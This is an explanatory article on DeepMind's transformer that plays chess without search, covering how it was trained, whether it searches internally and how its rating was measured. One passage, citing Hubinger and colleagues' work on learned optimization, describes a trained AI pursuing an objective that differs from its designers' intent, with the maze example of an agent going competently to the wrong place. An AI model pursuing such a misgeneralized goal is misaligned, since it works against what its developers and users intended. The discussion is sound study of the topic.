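# Strong chess from transformers trained without explicit search

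## Chess engines, search and the question the result raises

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to predict how highly the chess engine Stockfish would rate each possible move. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is about grandmaster level. It played without explicit search, meaning that no program around the network played out moves, evaluated the resulting positions and used those evaluations to choose a move.

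Strong chess engines have almost always used search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) sorts grandmaster-level chess systems into three families. Stockfish and IBM's Deep Blue use classical search through a tree of moves. AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, use a neural network to guide the search. DeepMind's 2024 system uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, without search. How surprising that is depends on how much search contributes to the playing strength of the other two families.

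### How search and evaluation work together

A chess engine needs a way to judge a position without looking further ahead. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, offered a rough formula that gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. Black's total is then subtracted from White's, so a positive result favours White. Chess programmers call such a formula an evaluation function.

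The trouble is that it misfires in the middle of an exchange. Suppose material is level and White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. Right after the capture the count reads +1. One half-move later (a half-move is one move by one player) Black takes the queen and the count reads −8. The cure is to play the line out a little further before counting, as in this small tree, which ignores the points for mobility:

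| White's move | Black's reply | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | Pawn takes queen | −8 |
| Queen takes pawn | Black overlooks the queen | +1 |
| Quiet move | Quiet reply | 0 |
| Quiet move | Reply that weakens a black pawn | +0.5 |

Black moves second and wants the number low, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest evaluation among its replies: −8 for the capture, 0 for the quiet move. White wants the number high and plays the quiet move. This procedure is minimax. If P(i, j) is the position after White's move i and Black's reply j, and f is the evaluation function, White plays the move i that attains

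max over i of [ min over j of f(P(i, j)) ].

Shannon's diagram shows three moves for White and three replies to each. Black chooses the reply with the lowest score, which gives White's moves scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. A deeper search alternates between taking the maximum and the minimum for as many half-moves as the machine can compute.

An engine can check every line only a few moves ahead, because the number of positions grows too quickly. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, a figure Shannon took from averages over master games. Two half-moves therefore lead to 30 × 30 = 900 positions, four lead to 810,000, and eight lead to some 656 billion. Shannon estimated that a search from the first move to the end of the game would cover 10^120 variations, which would take a machine more than 10^90 years at a million variations per second. He also considered a dictionary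 that lists the right move for every position, but dismissed it because there are roughly 10^43 positions. DeepMind's network, with 270 million parameters, is far too small to store a move for each of them, so whatever it does must also work on positions that were not in its training data.

Classical engines skip most of the tree. Alpha-beta pruning drops a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than an alternative the engine has already examined. In the table above, an engine that had looked at the quiet move first (worth 0) could abandon the queen capture on finding the recapture at −8, without examining Black's other replies. The final choice is the same as under full minimax. If the engine examines the best moves first, the number of positions falls to the order of its square root, so a tree of 810,000 shrinks to something closer to a thousand. Stockfish also makes riskier cuts, searches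 promising lines more deeply, and plays out pending captures before it evaluates a position. Recent versions use a small neural network for the evaluation, but the core search is still classical, as Dionisopoulos and colleagues note.

### Networks that guide a search, and networks alone

AlphaZero replaced the hand-made formula with a network that learned from games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network as a function (p, v) = f(s), where s is a position. The first output, p, gives a probability to every move, which in effect provides a shortlist of moves worth considering. A network, or part of one, that produces these probabilities is called a policy network. The second output, v, estimates the outcome of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and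 the part that produces it is called a value network.

Monte Carlo tree search uses both the policy and the value estimate. The program simulates many lines from the current position. At each step, it favours moves that the policy rates highly, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier lines have not visited much. When a line reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program averages that value into its record for every move along the line. After the last simulation, it normally plays the move it visited most. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the policy as controlling the breadth of the tree and the value estimate as controlling its depth. This guidance lets the program search far fewer positions. Silver and colleagues counted 80,000 positions per second for AlphaZero against 70 million for the Stockfish of the day, and AlphaZero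 lost none of their 100 match games.

AlphaZero's training then adjusts v towards the actual result of each game and p towards the proportions in which the search visited the moves. The policy network thus learns to name, without searching, the move that a whole search would have preferred. DeepMind's transformer also learned from search results, but these came from Stockfish, which spent 50 milliseconds on each move it judged. Training one system to reproduce the outputs of another, usually slower, system is called distillation. The student learns to match the teacher's answers, but the procedure does not require it to reach them by the teacher's method.

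A transformer computes its output in a forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers. DeepMind's largest model has 16 layers. To choose a move, it does one forward pass per legal move. Each pass returns an action-value, the estimated chance of winning after that move, and the model plays the move with the highest value. A conventional engine can keep enlarging its search tree until its time runs out, but a forward pass always ends after the last layer. When evaluating a move, the transformer doesn't receive the positions that could follow the opponent's replies, so any account it takes of those replies has to happen within the 16 layers.

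### What an Elo difference means

Ratings in the Elo system predict scores, where a win counts one point and a draw half a point. If player A has the rating R_A and player B the rating R_B, the expected score of A per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Under the Elo formula, players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 412 points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(412/400)), or about 0.085. That is 8.5 points over 100 games, which could come from 17 draws and 83 losses. The rating gap is roughly the same between DeepMind's transformer and its oracle, the Stockfish setting that supplied its training labels, when both play mostly against other programs on Lichess.

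The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, which is meaningful only if both players were rated in the same pool. In April 2026, Dionisopoulos and colleagues found Stockfish rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a rating list for computer programs. From that 208-point difference, the formula predicts that Leela would score about 23% against Stockfish. It can't predict how the transformer would score against Stockfish, because the transformer's rating of 2895 comes from Lichess, where it played different opponents.

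### Three readings of strong play without explicit search

The transformer runs without a search program, but what happens inside its forward pass is still an open question. The result has at least three possible interpretations.

The most modest reading is that the network plays by pattern recognition. It judges the present board by its features, without representing any later move or position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) give the example of a knight fork, where a network could learn purely from what a fork looks like that attacking two pieces at once is usually good. They also point to earlier findings that networks of this general type tend to add up the results of many shallow calculations, which would suit a large collection of such rules. If this reading is right, the network should make mistakes in familiar-looking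 positions where the right move depends on one detail several moves ahead. Researchers should also find no trace of future moves inside the network, or only traces they can erase without changing the output.

Neither mistakes in play nor successes can settle this question on their own. A search that stopped after four half-moves would also miss a trick at the sixth. Ruoss and colleagues attribute their network's puzzle solutions to good value estimates used greedily, meaning that it takes the best-scoring move each time and carries no plan from one move to the next. That describes how the network's outputs become moves, but not how the network arrived at such good estimates.

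The most ambitious interpretation is learned search, meaning that training has produced a process inside the layers that generates continuations, evaluates where they lead and chooses by comparing them. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that layers could carry out the successive steps of a search, so a deeper network could search more deeply. When they varied the number of layers and held the number of parameters constant, performance rose up to about eight layers and then levelled off. This fits learned search but is weak evidence for it, because a pattern detector built on other pattern detectors also needs layers.

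Better evidence of search would show that the network represents two or more rival lines, attaches a value to each, and changes its choice when an experimenter alters one of the values. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview for his podcast on AI risk, Filan describes a clean test. In a position with two routes to checkmate, one by the knight and one by the rook, the network prefers the knight. An experimenter suppresses whatever inside the network represents the knight's later mating move and checks whether the network switches to the rook. Jenner replied that his group had briefly tried something similar on Leela's network, in a few positions they set up themselves. Interfering with one of two winning moves left the network's evaluation high, while interfering with both lowered it. A maximum over alternatives behaves this way, and taking a maximum is the top step of minimax.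 But the group never found a rigorous way to test this across many puzzles and left it out of the paper, so the result is only a hint.

Look-ahead without search lies between these two. The network holds information about a future move or position, and that information affects the present choice, but the network does not have to compare lines of play. For example, it might detect that a rook could give mate on a certain square and therefore favour the move that clears the way. A researcher could support this explanation by reading the future move off the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and showing that damage to that information harms the present choice more than similar damage elsewhere. Reading the move off is not enough, because a decoder trained on so many numbers may pick up a correlation that the network never uses.

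Jenner and colleagues report both observations for Leela's network on difficult puzzles that it solves, but say they did not test whether it compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, claims evidence that it considers several. Neither study examined the internals of DeepMind's model. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also have learned look-ahead or search, given its similar architecture and strength. This is a reasonable guess, but the two networks learned from different labels and receive the board in different forms.

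Each reading may also hold for only some positions. A quiet position with one obvious move needs little calculation, and Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were hard for a weaker network because look-ahead was more likely to show up in them. Jenner guesses in the interview that some look-ahead always happens, but that it affects the output only when simpler rules don't settle the move.

Which reading is right also matters to researchers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, for a reason set out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer,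 since a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without optimizing for anything. If training produces an optimizer, its objective is whatever did well in training, which may differ from what the designers wanted. In the paper's example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red may have learned to seek red things, and once the doors are blue it will competently go to the wrong place. The paper also argues that a plain network that estimates the value of each action and takes the best would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. DeepMind's transformer chooses its moves in that way, although it learned from Stockfish's labels rather than by trial and error. Its strength therefore means either that it performs some such search internally or that good chess needs less search than Hubinger and colleagues supposed. Jenner told Filan that this worry was part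 of his motive for studying Leela. He added that chess probably gives unusually clean results, and that planning inside a language model might look quite different.

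## How DeepMind's transformer was trained and how it picks a move

DeepMind's network does no explicit search when it plays, but it learned only from labels that Stockfish 16 produced by searching. Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million Lichess games from February 2023, most of them between human players of widely varying strength, and split them into positions. About 530 million positions remained after they removed duplicates. They used the games only for their positions, so the training data doesn't include who won or which move the player chose. The team released the dataset as ChessBench.

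### Fifteen billion labels

Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which Ruoss and colleagues admit is an unconventional way to run it. For a position with 30 legal moves, that adds up to 1.5 seconds, and an engine would normally spend most of that time on the few moves that look promising. Here a move that gives away the queen got as much time as the best move, so the network had careful scores for bad moves as well as good ones. Most of the labels are low, since most legal moves don't help the player.

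The positions average 29 legal moves, close to Shannon's figure of 30, so the dataset holds 15,316,914,724 labels. At 50 milliseconds each, they took

15.3 billion × 0.05 s ≈ 766 million s ≈ 8,864 days

of Stockfish time, or about 24 years if a single copy of the engine had done all the work. Yoav Goldberg (2024), who posted a critique of the paper in the month it appeared, estimates that Stockfish can examine about 250,000 positions in 50 milliseconds on a four-core processor. If that held for DeepMind's machines, the labels rest on nearly 4 × 10^15 positions. All of this search took place before training began.

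### What the network receives

For example, White might open by moving the king's pawn two squares, and Black might reply by moving the f-pawn one square, a poor move that exposes the black king. White then has 30 legal moves.

The program writes the position as a line of text, in a fixed-length version of a standard chess notation called FEN. The first 64 characters are the squares of the board, with capital letters for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and a dot for an empty square. The row with Black's advanced pawn reads `.....p..` and the row with White's reads `....P...`. The remaining characters in this example are:

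- `w`, because White is to move
- `KQkq`, because both players may still castle on either side
- `-.`, because no pawn can be captured en passant
- `0.`, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, which matters for a drawing rule
- `2..`, the number of the current move

Ruoss and colleagues give the total length of the board string as 77 characters, although the fields they describe add up to 76. Each character becomes one token, the unit of input for a transformer, and one more token stands for the move being evaluated. The team listed every combination of starting and landing square that can occur in chess, with promotions as separate entries, and gave each of the resulting 1,968 moves its own token. To evaluate moving the queen's pawn forward two squares, the network receives the board string followed by the token for `d2d4`.

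The text contains no earlier positions, so the network can't detect when a position has already occurred twice and a third occurrence would allow a draw.

### From a Stockfish score to a label

Suppose that Stockfish rates `d2d4` in this position at +100 centipawns, a one-pawn advantage for White. Ruoss and colleagues convert a score of c centipawns into a winning chance with a formula from Lichess:

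w(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c)).

A score of 0 becomes 50%, and +100 becomes 1/(1 + e^(−0.368)), or about 59.1%. The curve flattens as the advantage grows, with +300 giving 75.1% and +1,000 giving 97.5%.

Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to give a probability to each bin instead of outputting this percentage directly. Our move, at 59.1%, falls in the 76th bin, which runs from 58.6% to 59.4%. A bin covers 8 or 9 centipawns near equality and nearly 90 around +1,000. Every evaluation above about +1,316 falls in the top bin together with every forced mate, so training on these labels does not teach the network to prefer a quick win to a slow one.

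In the first version of the paper, which already reported the rating of 2895, the label put all its weight on the correct bin. Such a label treats a guess one bin away as no better than a guess fifty bins away. The revised version spreads the weight over neighbouring bins, a method called HL-Gauss, for which Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, give the details. They centre a normal distribution on the exact value w and give each bin the share of the distribution that lies inside it:

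p_i = Φ((r_i − w) / σ) − Φ((l_i − w) / σ).

Here l_i and r_i are the left and right edges of bin i, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the amount of smoothing. Farebrother and colleagues set σ to 0.75 of a bin's width, which for 128 bins is 0.75/128, or about 0.0059. The revised DeepMind paper rounds this to 0.05, which looks like a slip, since it would spread each label over about 40 bins instead of about six. With the smaller value, the label for `d2d4` comes out as follows:

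| Bin | Winning chance | One-bin label | Smoothed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74th | 57.0–57.8% | 0 | 1% |
| 75th | 57.8–58.6% | 0 | 18% |
| 76th | 58.6–59.4% | 100% | 49% |
| 77th | 59.4–60.2% | 0 | 28% |
| 78th | 60.2–60.9% | 0 | 4% |

The smoothed label also preserves where the score fell within its bin, which the one-bin label loses. The average of the bin centres, weighted by the smoothed label's probabilities, is 59.1%, the value we started with. With the one-bin label, every score in the 76th bin gives the same average, 59.0%, which is the centre of that bin.

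Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy between the label and the network's output,

L = −Σ_i p_i log P(i | s, a),

where P(i | s, a) is the probability the network gives to bin i for move a in position s. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match.

Farebrother and colleagues measured the effect of smoothing by training networks of DeepMind's three sizes on the same data with both kinds of label. They tested the networks on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, positions with one correct sequence of moves. Smoothing improved the results. The largest network solved 93.5% of the puzzles with one-bin labels, and with smoothed labels it nearly matched AlphaZero, which solved 95.8% using a search of 400 simulations. They trained only one network per setting, so it's unclear how much of the gain another run would reproduce.

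They left out ordinary regression, where the network outputs a single number, because they believed Ruoss and colleagues had shown that it does worse. The evidence is mixed. In DeepMind's test with small networks, regression solved slightly more puzzles (82.6% against 81.3%) but picked Stockfish's top move less often (58.9% against 62.3%).

### Choosing a move

For each of White's 30 legal moves, the network returns 128 probabilities, and the program averages the bins' values z_i with these probabilities as weights:

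Q(s, a) = Σ_i z_i P(i | s, a).

It then plays the move with the highest Q. In rated games, the program makes its first five moves slightly random so that opponents can't replay a winning line. It draws each of these moves with probability proportional to e^(Q/0.005), so a move one percentage point worse than the best is played about a seventh as often as the best one.

Because the program compares averages, the bins can be coarse. Two moves whose values fall in the same wide bin can still get different averages if the network puts more probability on a neighbouring bin for one of them. A small network with 16 bins, each more than six percentage points wide, solved 83.0% of the puzzles, compared with 83.7% with 256 bins.

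Averaging also determines what happens when the network can't work out a tactic. For example, a sacrifice might give a 95% chance of winning if it works and 20% if it fails. A network that can't tell whether it works would ideally put half its weight near each value, for an average of 57.5%, and the program would prefer the quiet `d2d4` at 59.1%. An explicit search would play out the sacrifice and replace the average with one of the two values. The network can settle on one of them only if its layers work out the tactic.

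### Whether trying every legal move is a search

The program still tries every legal move and picks the one with the best result, which resembles a search one half-move deep. Ruoss and colleagues discuss this objection for a variant that evaluates positions instead of moves. This variant makes each legal move, has the network evaluate the resulting position, and chooses the move that leaves the opponent worst off. They concede that this "may be considered a version of 1-step search" and do not claim that the variant plays without search.

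They do make the claim for the main system, since its program never makes the move on the board. The network gets the old position and the name of the move. The difference is smaller than it sounds. If T(s, a) is the position after move a, and V is the winning chance of the player to move there, then with perfect evaluations

Q(s, a) = 1 − V(T(s, a)).

Computing T(s, a) mostly means moving a piece from one square to another, which a network could plausibly learn to do in its early layers. The paper's comparisons are also loose about what counts as search. They list AlphaZero's value network as playing without search, although the program that chose its moves ran a search of depth one.

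The loop over legal moves explains very little of the system's strength, even if we call it a search, because it stops before the opponent's first reply. That is too early to show that capturing a defended pawn with the queen loses the queen. To avoid such blunders, the network must give the capture a low value based on the position before the queen moves.

Each forward pass scores one of White's moves without access to the scores of the others, and the moves are compared outside the network. Any search the network learned would therefore have to start with Black's replies. Leela's policy network covers all moves in a single pass, so it must compare the player's own moves internally.

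### What the network should predict

Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets. The main system predicts action-values. The position-scoring variant predicts state-values, the winning chance of the player to move. The third variant, which they call behavioural cloning, predicts only Stockfish's best move. It needs a single forward pass per turn, and the program ignores any illegal moves. Because it doesn't loop over moves, the objection that the system searches one move ahead doesn't apply to it.

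For these comparisons they used networks with 9 million parameters. The Elo figures come from matches between the three and show the lead over behavioural cloning:

| Target | Labels from 1 million games | Puzzles solved | Elo lead, same games | Elo lead, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 1.6 billion | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State-value | 55 million | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
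| Best move only | 55 million | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The network that predicts action-values did far better than the other two when all three learned from the same games, but a game yields about 29 times as many action-values as state-values. When each network got 40 million labels, the lead over state-values disappeared. The 12-point difference in the last column is well within the margins of error, which are 22 points for both networks. The main benefit of predicting action-values is therefore that each game provides more labels. The action-value network was still better at ranking all the legal moves from best to worst, which is close to what it was trained to do.

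Behavioural cloning remained about 250 points behind, which corresponds to a score of roughly 19% against either of the others. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that its labels contain too little information. If one move has a winning chance of 59.1% and another 59.0%, only the first is labelled correct, and the second is labelled the same way as a blunder. They expect that training on Stockfish's scores for all the moves would largely close the gap. They did not test this, so the variant's weakness doesn't show that a network needs the loop over legal moves to play well.

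The DeepMind team also varied how long Stockfish searched to produce each label. Small networks trained on 1 million games solved 84.0% of the puzzles with labels that took 0.05 seconds, 85.4% with 0.1 seconds, 84.3% with 0.2 seconds and 83.3% with 0.5 seconds, so searching ten times as long brought no visible gain. Labeling 1 million games at 0.5 seconds per label takes about 9,300 days of engine time, slightly more than labeling all 10 million games at 0.05 seconds. The team was evidently right to use its engine time to label more positions rather than search each one longer. A larger network might still benefit from longer searches, since a small one may be unable to learn the fine points they uncover.

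### What the number of layers shows

In their test of network depth, Ruoss and colleagues write that transformers may "roll out iterative computation (which arises in search) across layers". A forward pass has no loop, so to search this way the network would have to learn a copy of the repeated step (make a move, look at the replies, evaluate) in each of several successive layers.

The team trained small networks of different depths on 1 million games and made the shallower ones wider, so that all had the same number of parameters. The two versions of the paper give different results for the share of puzzles solved:

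| Layers | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 79.5% |
| 16 | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| 32 | not tested | 79.5% |

In the revised version, the two-layer network scores 14 points higher than the four-layer one. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of puzzles, because the standard error of such a difference is only about 2 points with 1,000 puzzles. In the first version, the four-layer network is ahead by the same margin. The most likely explanation is that a training run went wrong, although the loss also changed between versions, which makes the comparison inexact. The differences between 8, 16 and 32 layers are small enough to be noise.

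In both versions, eight layers do much better than two, and further layers add nothing measurable. A search should keep improving as the network gets deeper, but this plateau doesn't rule out search, because the deeper networks in the test were also narrower. A learned search has to keep track of several lines at once, and a network with 32 narrow layers may have enough steps for a long line but too little room for the alternatives. The networks were also about a thirtieth of the size of the full model and learned from a tenth of the games, and they may have been too small to learn a search that the full model could learn. An extra half-move of search would also help only with puzzles that need it, so an average over all puzzles could hide the gain. Testing whether extra layers help most on the puzzles with the longest solutions would be more informative.

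By a rough calculation, any search inside the network would have to be very selective and follow a few promising lines. The largest network has 16 layers and passes 1,024 numbers per token from one layer to the next, or about 80,000 numbers for the 78 tokens of board and move. A full tree of four half-moves contains some 810,000 positions, so the network couldn't hold even one number for each. An ordinary program avoids this problem by examining the positions one after another, but 16 layers are too few steps for that.

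### Goldberg's objection: the labels did the work

Goldberg attributes much of the result to the training signal. He criticizes the paper's readers more than the paper, which he calls well written. Many readers concluded that a transformer can learn a game's rules and strategy from human games alone, and some drew lessons from this about what language models can learn from text.

Goldberg replies that the network didn't learn by watching. An observer who knows nothing about chess finds out who won each game, but not which moves were responsible. The winner may have made mistakes that the opponent failed to punish, and many moves make no difference to the result. Working out which moves deserve credit is a notoriously hard problem in machine learning. Stockfish's labels remove this problem by scoring each legal move separately, including the roughly 28 the player didn't make. In Goldberg's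 words, "there is a lot of search going on in training".

Goldberg also denies that the network learned the rules. The program gives it only legal moves to choose from, and the board string includes castling rights. The network can't apply the rule on repeated positions because it never receives the earlier ones. Showing it a single board also builds in the knowledge that earlier moves rarely matter. In positions that are already overwhelmingly won, the playing program uses Stockfish to choose among the network's top moves, which Goldberg thinks contradicts the claim to play without search.

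DeepMind's comparison of training targets supports Goldberg on the labels. With equal numbers of labels from the same engine, the network that learned winning chances was some 260 Elo points stronger than the one that learned only the best moves, so how much information each label carries matters a great deal. It is less clear how much the search behind the labels matters, because the shortest Stockfish thinking time tested was 50 milliseconds, which by Goldberg's own estimate is still enough for a quarter of a million positions. A better test would be to train the same network on evaluations Stockfish made without search, or on the moves the human players chose.

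Goldberg further concludes that the network learned to "pattern match from a given position to a strong move". This doesn't follow from his argument, because distillation doesn't determine how the network arrives at its answers.

Goldberg also misdescribes the labels in a way that makes pattern recognition look easier than it is. Each label is a winning chance converted from Stockfish's centipawn score, which assumes good play by both sides. He takes it to be the percentage of winning positions among the continuations Stockfish examined. Suppose a queen capture wins against 29 of Black's replies and loses to the thirtieth. By his description, the label would be near 97%, and a network could come close to that with a general impression of the position. The actual label is low because Stockfish's score depends on the thirtieth reply, so training penalises a network that doesn't account for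 that reply.

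## How strongly DeepMind's transformer plays

Ruoss and colleagues measured the transformer's playing strength in three ways. Against humans on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895. Stockfish, with the same settings that produced the training labels, reached 2713 on Lichess, but the two ratings are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of opponents. The network is still weaker than Stockfish, which finished 407 points ahead in DeepMind's own tournament, where the two met directly.

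### Three measurements

All the Lichess games were blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. DeepMind's bot (Lichess's term for an account run by a program) earned its 2895 rating in 174 games against humans, turning down challenges from other bots. A second account, which accepted challenges from anyone, reached 2299 over 228 games. The team reports that fewer than 4.5% of the games behind ratings earned this second way were against humans, or at most about ten of the 228.

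The third measurement was a tournament between seven players: DeepMind's three networks, the Stockfish oracle and three variants of AlphaZero. Each pair played 400 games, which makes 8,400 in total. A closed tournament yields only differences between ratings, so the team fixed the largest network at 2299, its rating among bots, and calculated the other ratings from there. The first version of the paper gives these figures:

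| Player | Lichess games, mostly against bots | Rating from those games | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 553 | 2054 | 2007 ± 15 |
| 136 million parameters | 169 | 2156 | 2224 ± 14 |
| 270 million parameters | 228 | 2299 | 2299 ± 14 |
| Stockfish oracle | 30 | 2713 | 2706 ± 20 |

The tournament therefore can't confirm the figure of 2299, but it does confirm the distance to Stockfish, which is 414 points on Lichess and 407 in the tournament. The close match is partly luck, since Stockfish played only 30 games on Lichess. For a player who scores E per game over n games without draws, the standard error of a rating is roughly

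174 / √(n × E × (1 − E)).

At a score of 50%, two standard errors are about 45 points for 228 games and about 125 for 30 games. By the same formula, games against much weaker opponents are a poor way to measure strength. If the network scored 95% against its human opponents, the margin of error over 174 games would be about 120 points either way. Ruoss and colleagues report margins of error only for the tournament. An error of 120 points would matter in judging whether the network plays at grandmaster level, but it is much smaller than the 596-point gap between 2895 and 2299.

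### What a Lichess rating measures

Lichess uses Glicko-2 ratings, while FIDE, the international chess federation, uses Elo. Both systems work on a similar scale, but Glicko-2 also tracks how reliable each rating is. According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, new players start at 1500, and the median stays close to that number.

Mark Glickman, who invented the Glicko rating system, shows why ratings need a measure of uncertainty with an example of two players who are both rated 1700. Under the US Chess Federation's version of Elo, the winner of their game gains 16 points and the loser drops 16, even if the winner has just come back after many years and the loser plays every weekend. The returning player's rating is much less certain, so it should change more. Glicko therefore gives every rating a deviation, and the player's true strength should be within two deviations of the rating 95%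 of the time. For a rating of 1850 with a deviation of 50, that range is 1750 to 1950. Glicko-2 adds a number for how erratic the player's results are.

Lichess doesn't follow Glicko-2 exactly. One of its contributors explains in *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* that the site updates ratings after every game, instead of processing games in batches as Glickman's method does, and never lets the rating deviation fall below a set minimum.

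None of this explains a gap of 596 points. The larger problem is that bots and humans rarely play each other in rated games. Adding 500 points to every bot's rating would not change the predicted result of any game between bots, so only games against humans can reveal that the bots are rated 500 points too low. Games between bots can't correct the error either, because the winner gains roughly as many points as the loser loses.

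There is good evidence that Lichess does underrate its bots. Ruoss and colleagues cite a blog post, *Exact Ratings for Everyone on Lichess* (Justaz, 2023), in which a Lichess user calculated all the ratings jointly from the site's November 2023 games. The program used, Ordo, adjusts initial guesses until they fit the results as well as possible. In one list, the top bot was rated 3954 and the best grandmaster came 84th with 3268. In another, the top bot was rated 4076 and the best grandmaster came 97th with 2955. On Lichess itself, the best bots are rated little higher than the best humans. The joint ratings predicted the winner slightly more often than Lichess's own (59.5% against 58.4% of decisive blitz games), but the lists include players with as few as ten games, so individual ratings may be far off.

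Programmers noticed the same thing earlier. In the forum discussion *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* (Kaufman and Sherwany, 2021), Amanj Sherwany reports that his engine Zahak was rated about 2400 in blitz on Lichess but 3270 on CCRL, a rating list for chess programs. CCRL ratings aren't on a human scale either, but Sherwany recalls that when Zahak's CCRL rating was only about 2100, it beat every human it played. He adds that people usually play bots in casual games, which don't count towards a rating.

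The rating of 2299 therefore probably understates how the network would do against humans. It is harder to tell whether 2895 overstates it, because Lichess's matchmaking doesn't pair humans with bots. The network's human opponents were people who had looked up a bot in a list and challenged it. Chessiverse, which offers chess bots to play against, finds that people concentrate less against bots and try sacrifices they would avoid in a serious game. If they play below their usual strength, the bot's rating comes out too high. Another participant in the forum discussion looked up the opponents of a different Lichess bot, MiniHuman, and found that 24 of 141 had broken the site's terms of service. Lichess refunds points lost to such accounts, but the figure suggests that people who challenge bots aren't a typical sample.

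### Where the gap of 596 points comes from

The network's Lichess rating against humans is so far above its rating against bots that, on a single scale, a player with the higher rating would be expected to beat one with the lower rating by 97 points to 3. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap, which may all be partly right. Humans tend to resign when the network is winning easily, while many bots play on and give it more chances to spoil the win. The ratings of the two pools may be miscalibrated. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than humans do.

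Resignations can explain only a small part of the gap between the two ratings. If the pools did share a scale and the network's true rating was 2895, it should score about 97 points in 100 games against bots rated 2299. Its own rating of 2299 implies a score of only about 50. A draw loses half a point, so to lose 47 points by failing to finish off won games, the network would have to draw 94 of the 97 games it should win. Stockfish's help in clearly won positions should also prevent some of these draws.

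Tactical mistakes alone also seem unlikely to explain the gap, although most of the losses to bots came down to a single blunder. The bots would have to punish a decisive mistake in nearly half of the games, and humans with the same rating would have to let almost all of these mistakes go unpunished. Miscalibrated rating pools can explain a gap of this size without such an extreme assumption. In Justaz's lists, the leading bots are roughly 700 and 1,100 points above the best grandmaster, a lead that Lichess's own ratings barely show. But Justaz found the largest errors among the strongest bots, so a bot rated 2299 may be off by less.

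Part of the gap may also arise because the network's style works better against humans than against engines. The DeepMind team recruited players of national master level and above to review its games. They described an aggressive style, with frequent sacrifices and moves that are difficult to answer, even when those moves aren't objectively best. In one game the network gave up a piece to expose the human's king. Stockfish rated the sacrifice as unjustified, but the opponent missed the precise moves needed for an advantage and blundered six moves later. A strong engine would be more likely to find those moves. One reviewer said that playing the network felt "as if you are not just hopelessly crushed", unlike playing a normal engine. The reviewers also thought the network would be useful for preparing openings, because professionals now look for slightly inferior moves that are hard to meet.

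Fairly simple experiments could separate these explanations. To measure the effect of resignations, the team could stop each game against a bot once Stockfish's evaluation is decisive, count it as a win and recalculate the rating. To measure the miscalibration, they could enter a conventional engine of similar strength through two accounts, one for humans only and one open to bots. If that engine also rated about 600 points higher among humans, the network's own weaknesses would explain little of the gap. They could measure the effect of tactical mistakes by adding a short search that rejects moves that lose material immediately, then checking whether the network gains more points among bots than among humans. Ruoss and colleagues did not investigate further because they did not consider the question central to their paper.

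### Does 2895 mean grandmaster level?

The grandmaster title, awarded by FIDE, requires a FIDE rating of at least 2500 and several norms, which are strong results in official tournaments that meet set conditions. The network has played no such tournaments, so "grandmaster level" can only mean that it plays about as well as people who hold the title. Checking this requires converting a Lichess blitz rating into a FIDE rating, and Lichess warns against comparing ratings across different pools.

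*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in February 2024, within weeks of the paper, is the best-known challenge to the "grandmaster-level" claim. The post questions how the program's strength was measured. It considers Goldberg's criticisms of the training method not that severe, since a program can play at grandmaster level without knowing the rule on repeated positions. It guesses that Lichess ratings are 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings for players of equal skill, and possibly more at the top, where the site mostly pairs people with weaker opponents. Former world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak Lichess rating is 500 points above his peak FIDE rating. On this view, 2900 on Lichess might only just be grandmaster level, and 2300 might correspond to a FIDE rating of 2000, well below grandmaster level.

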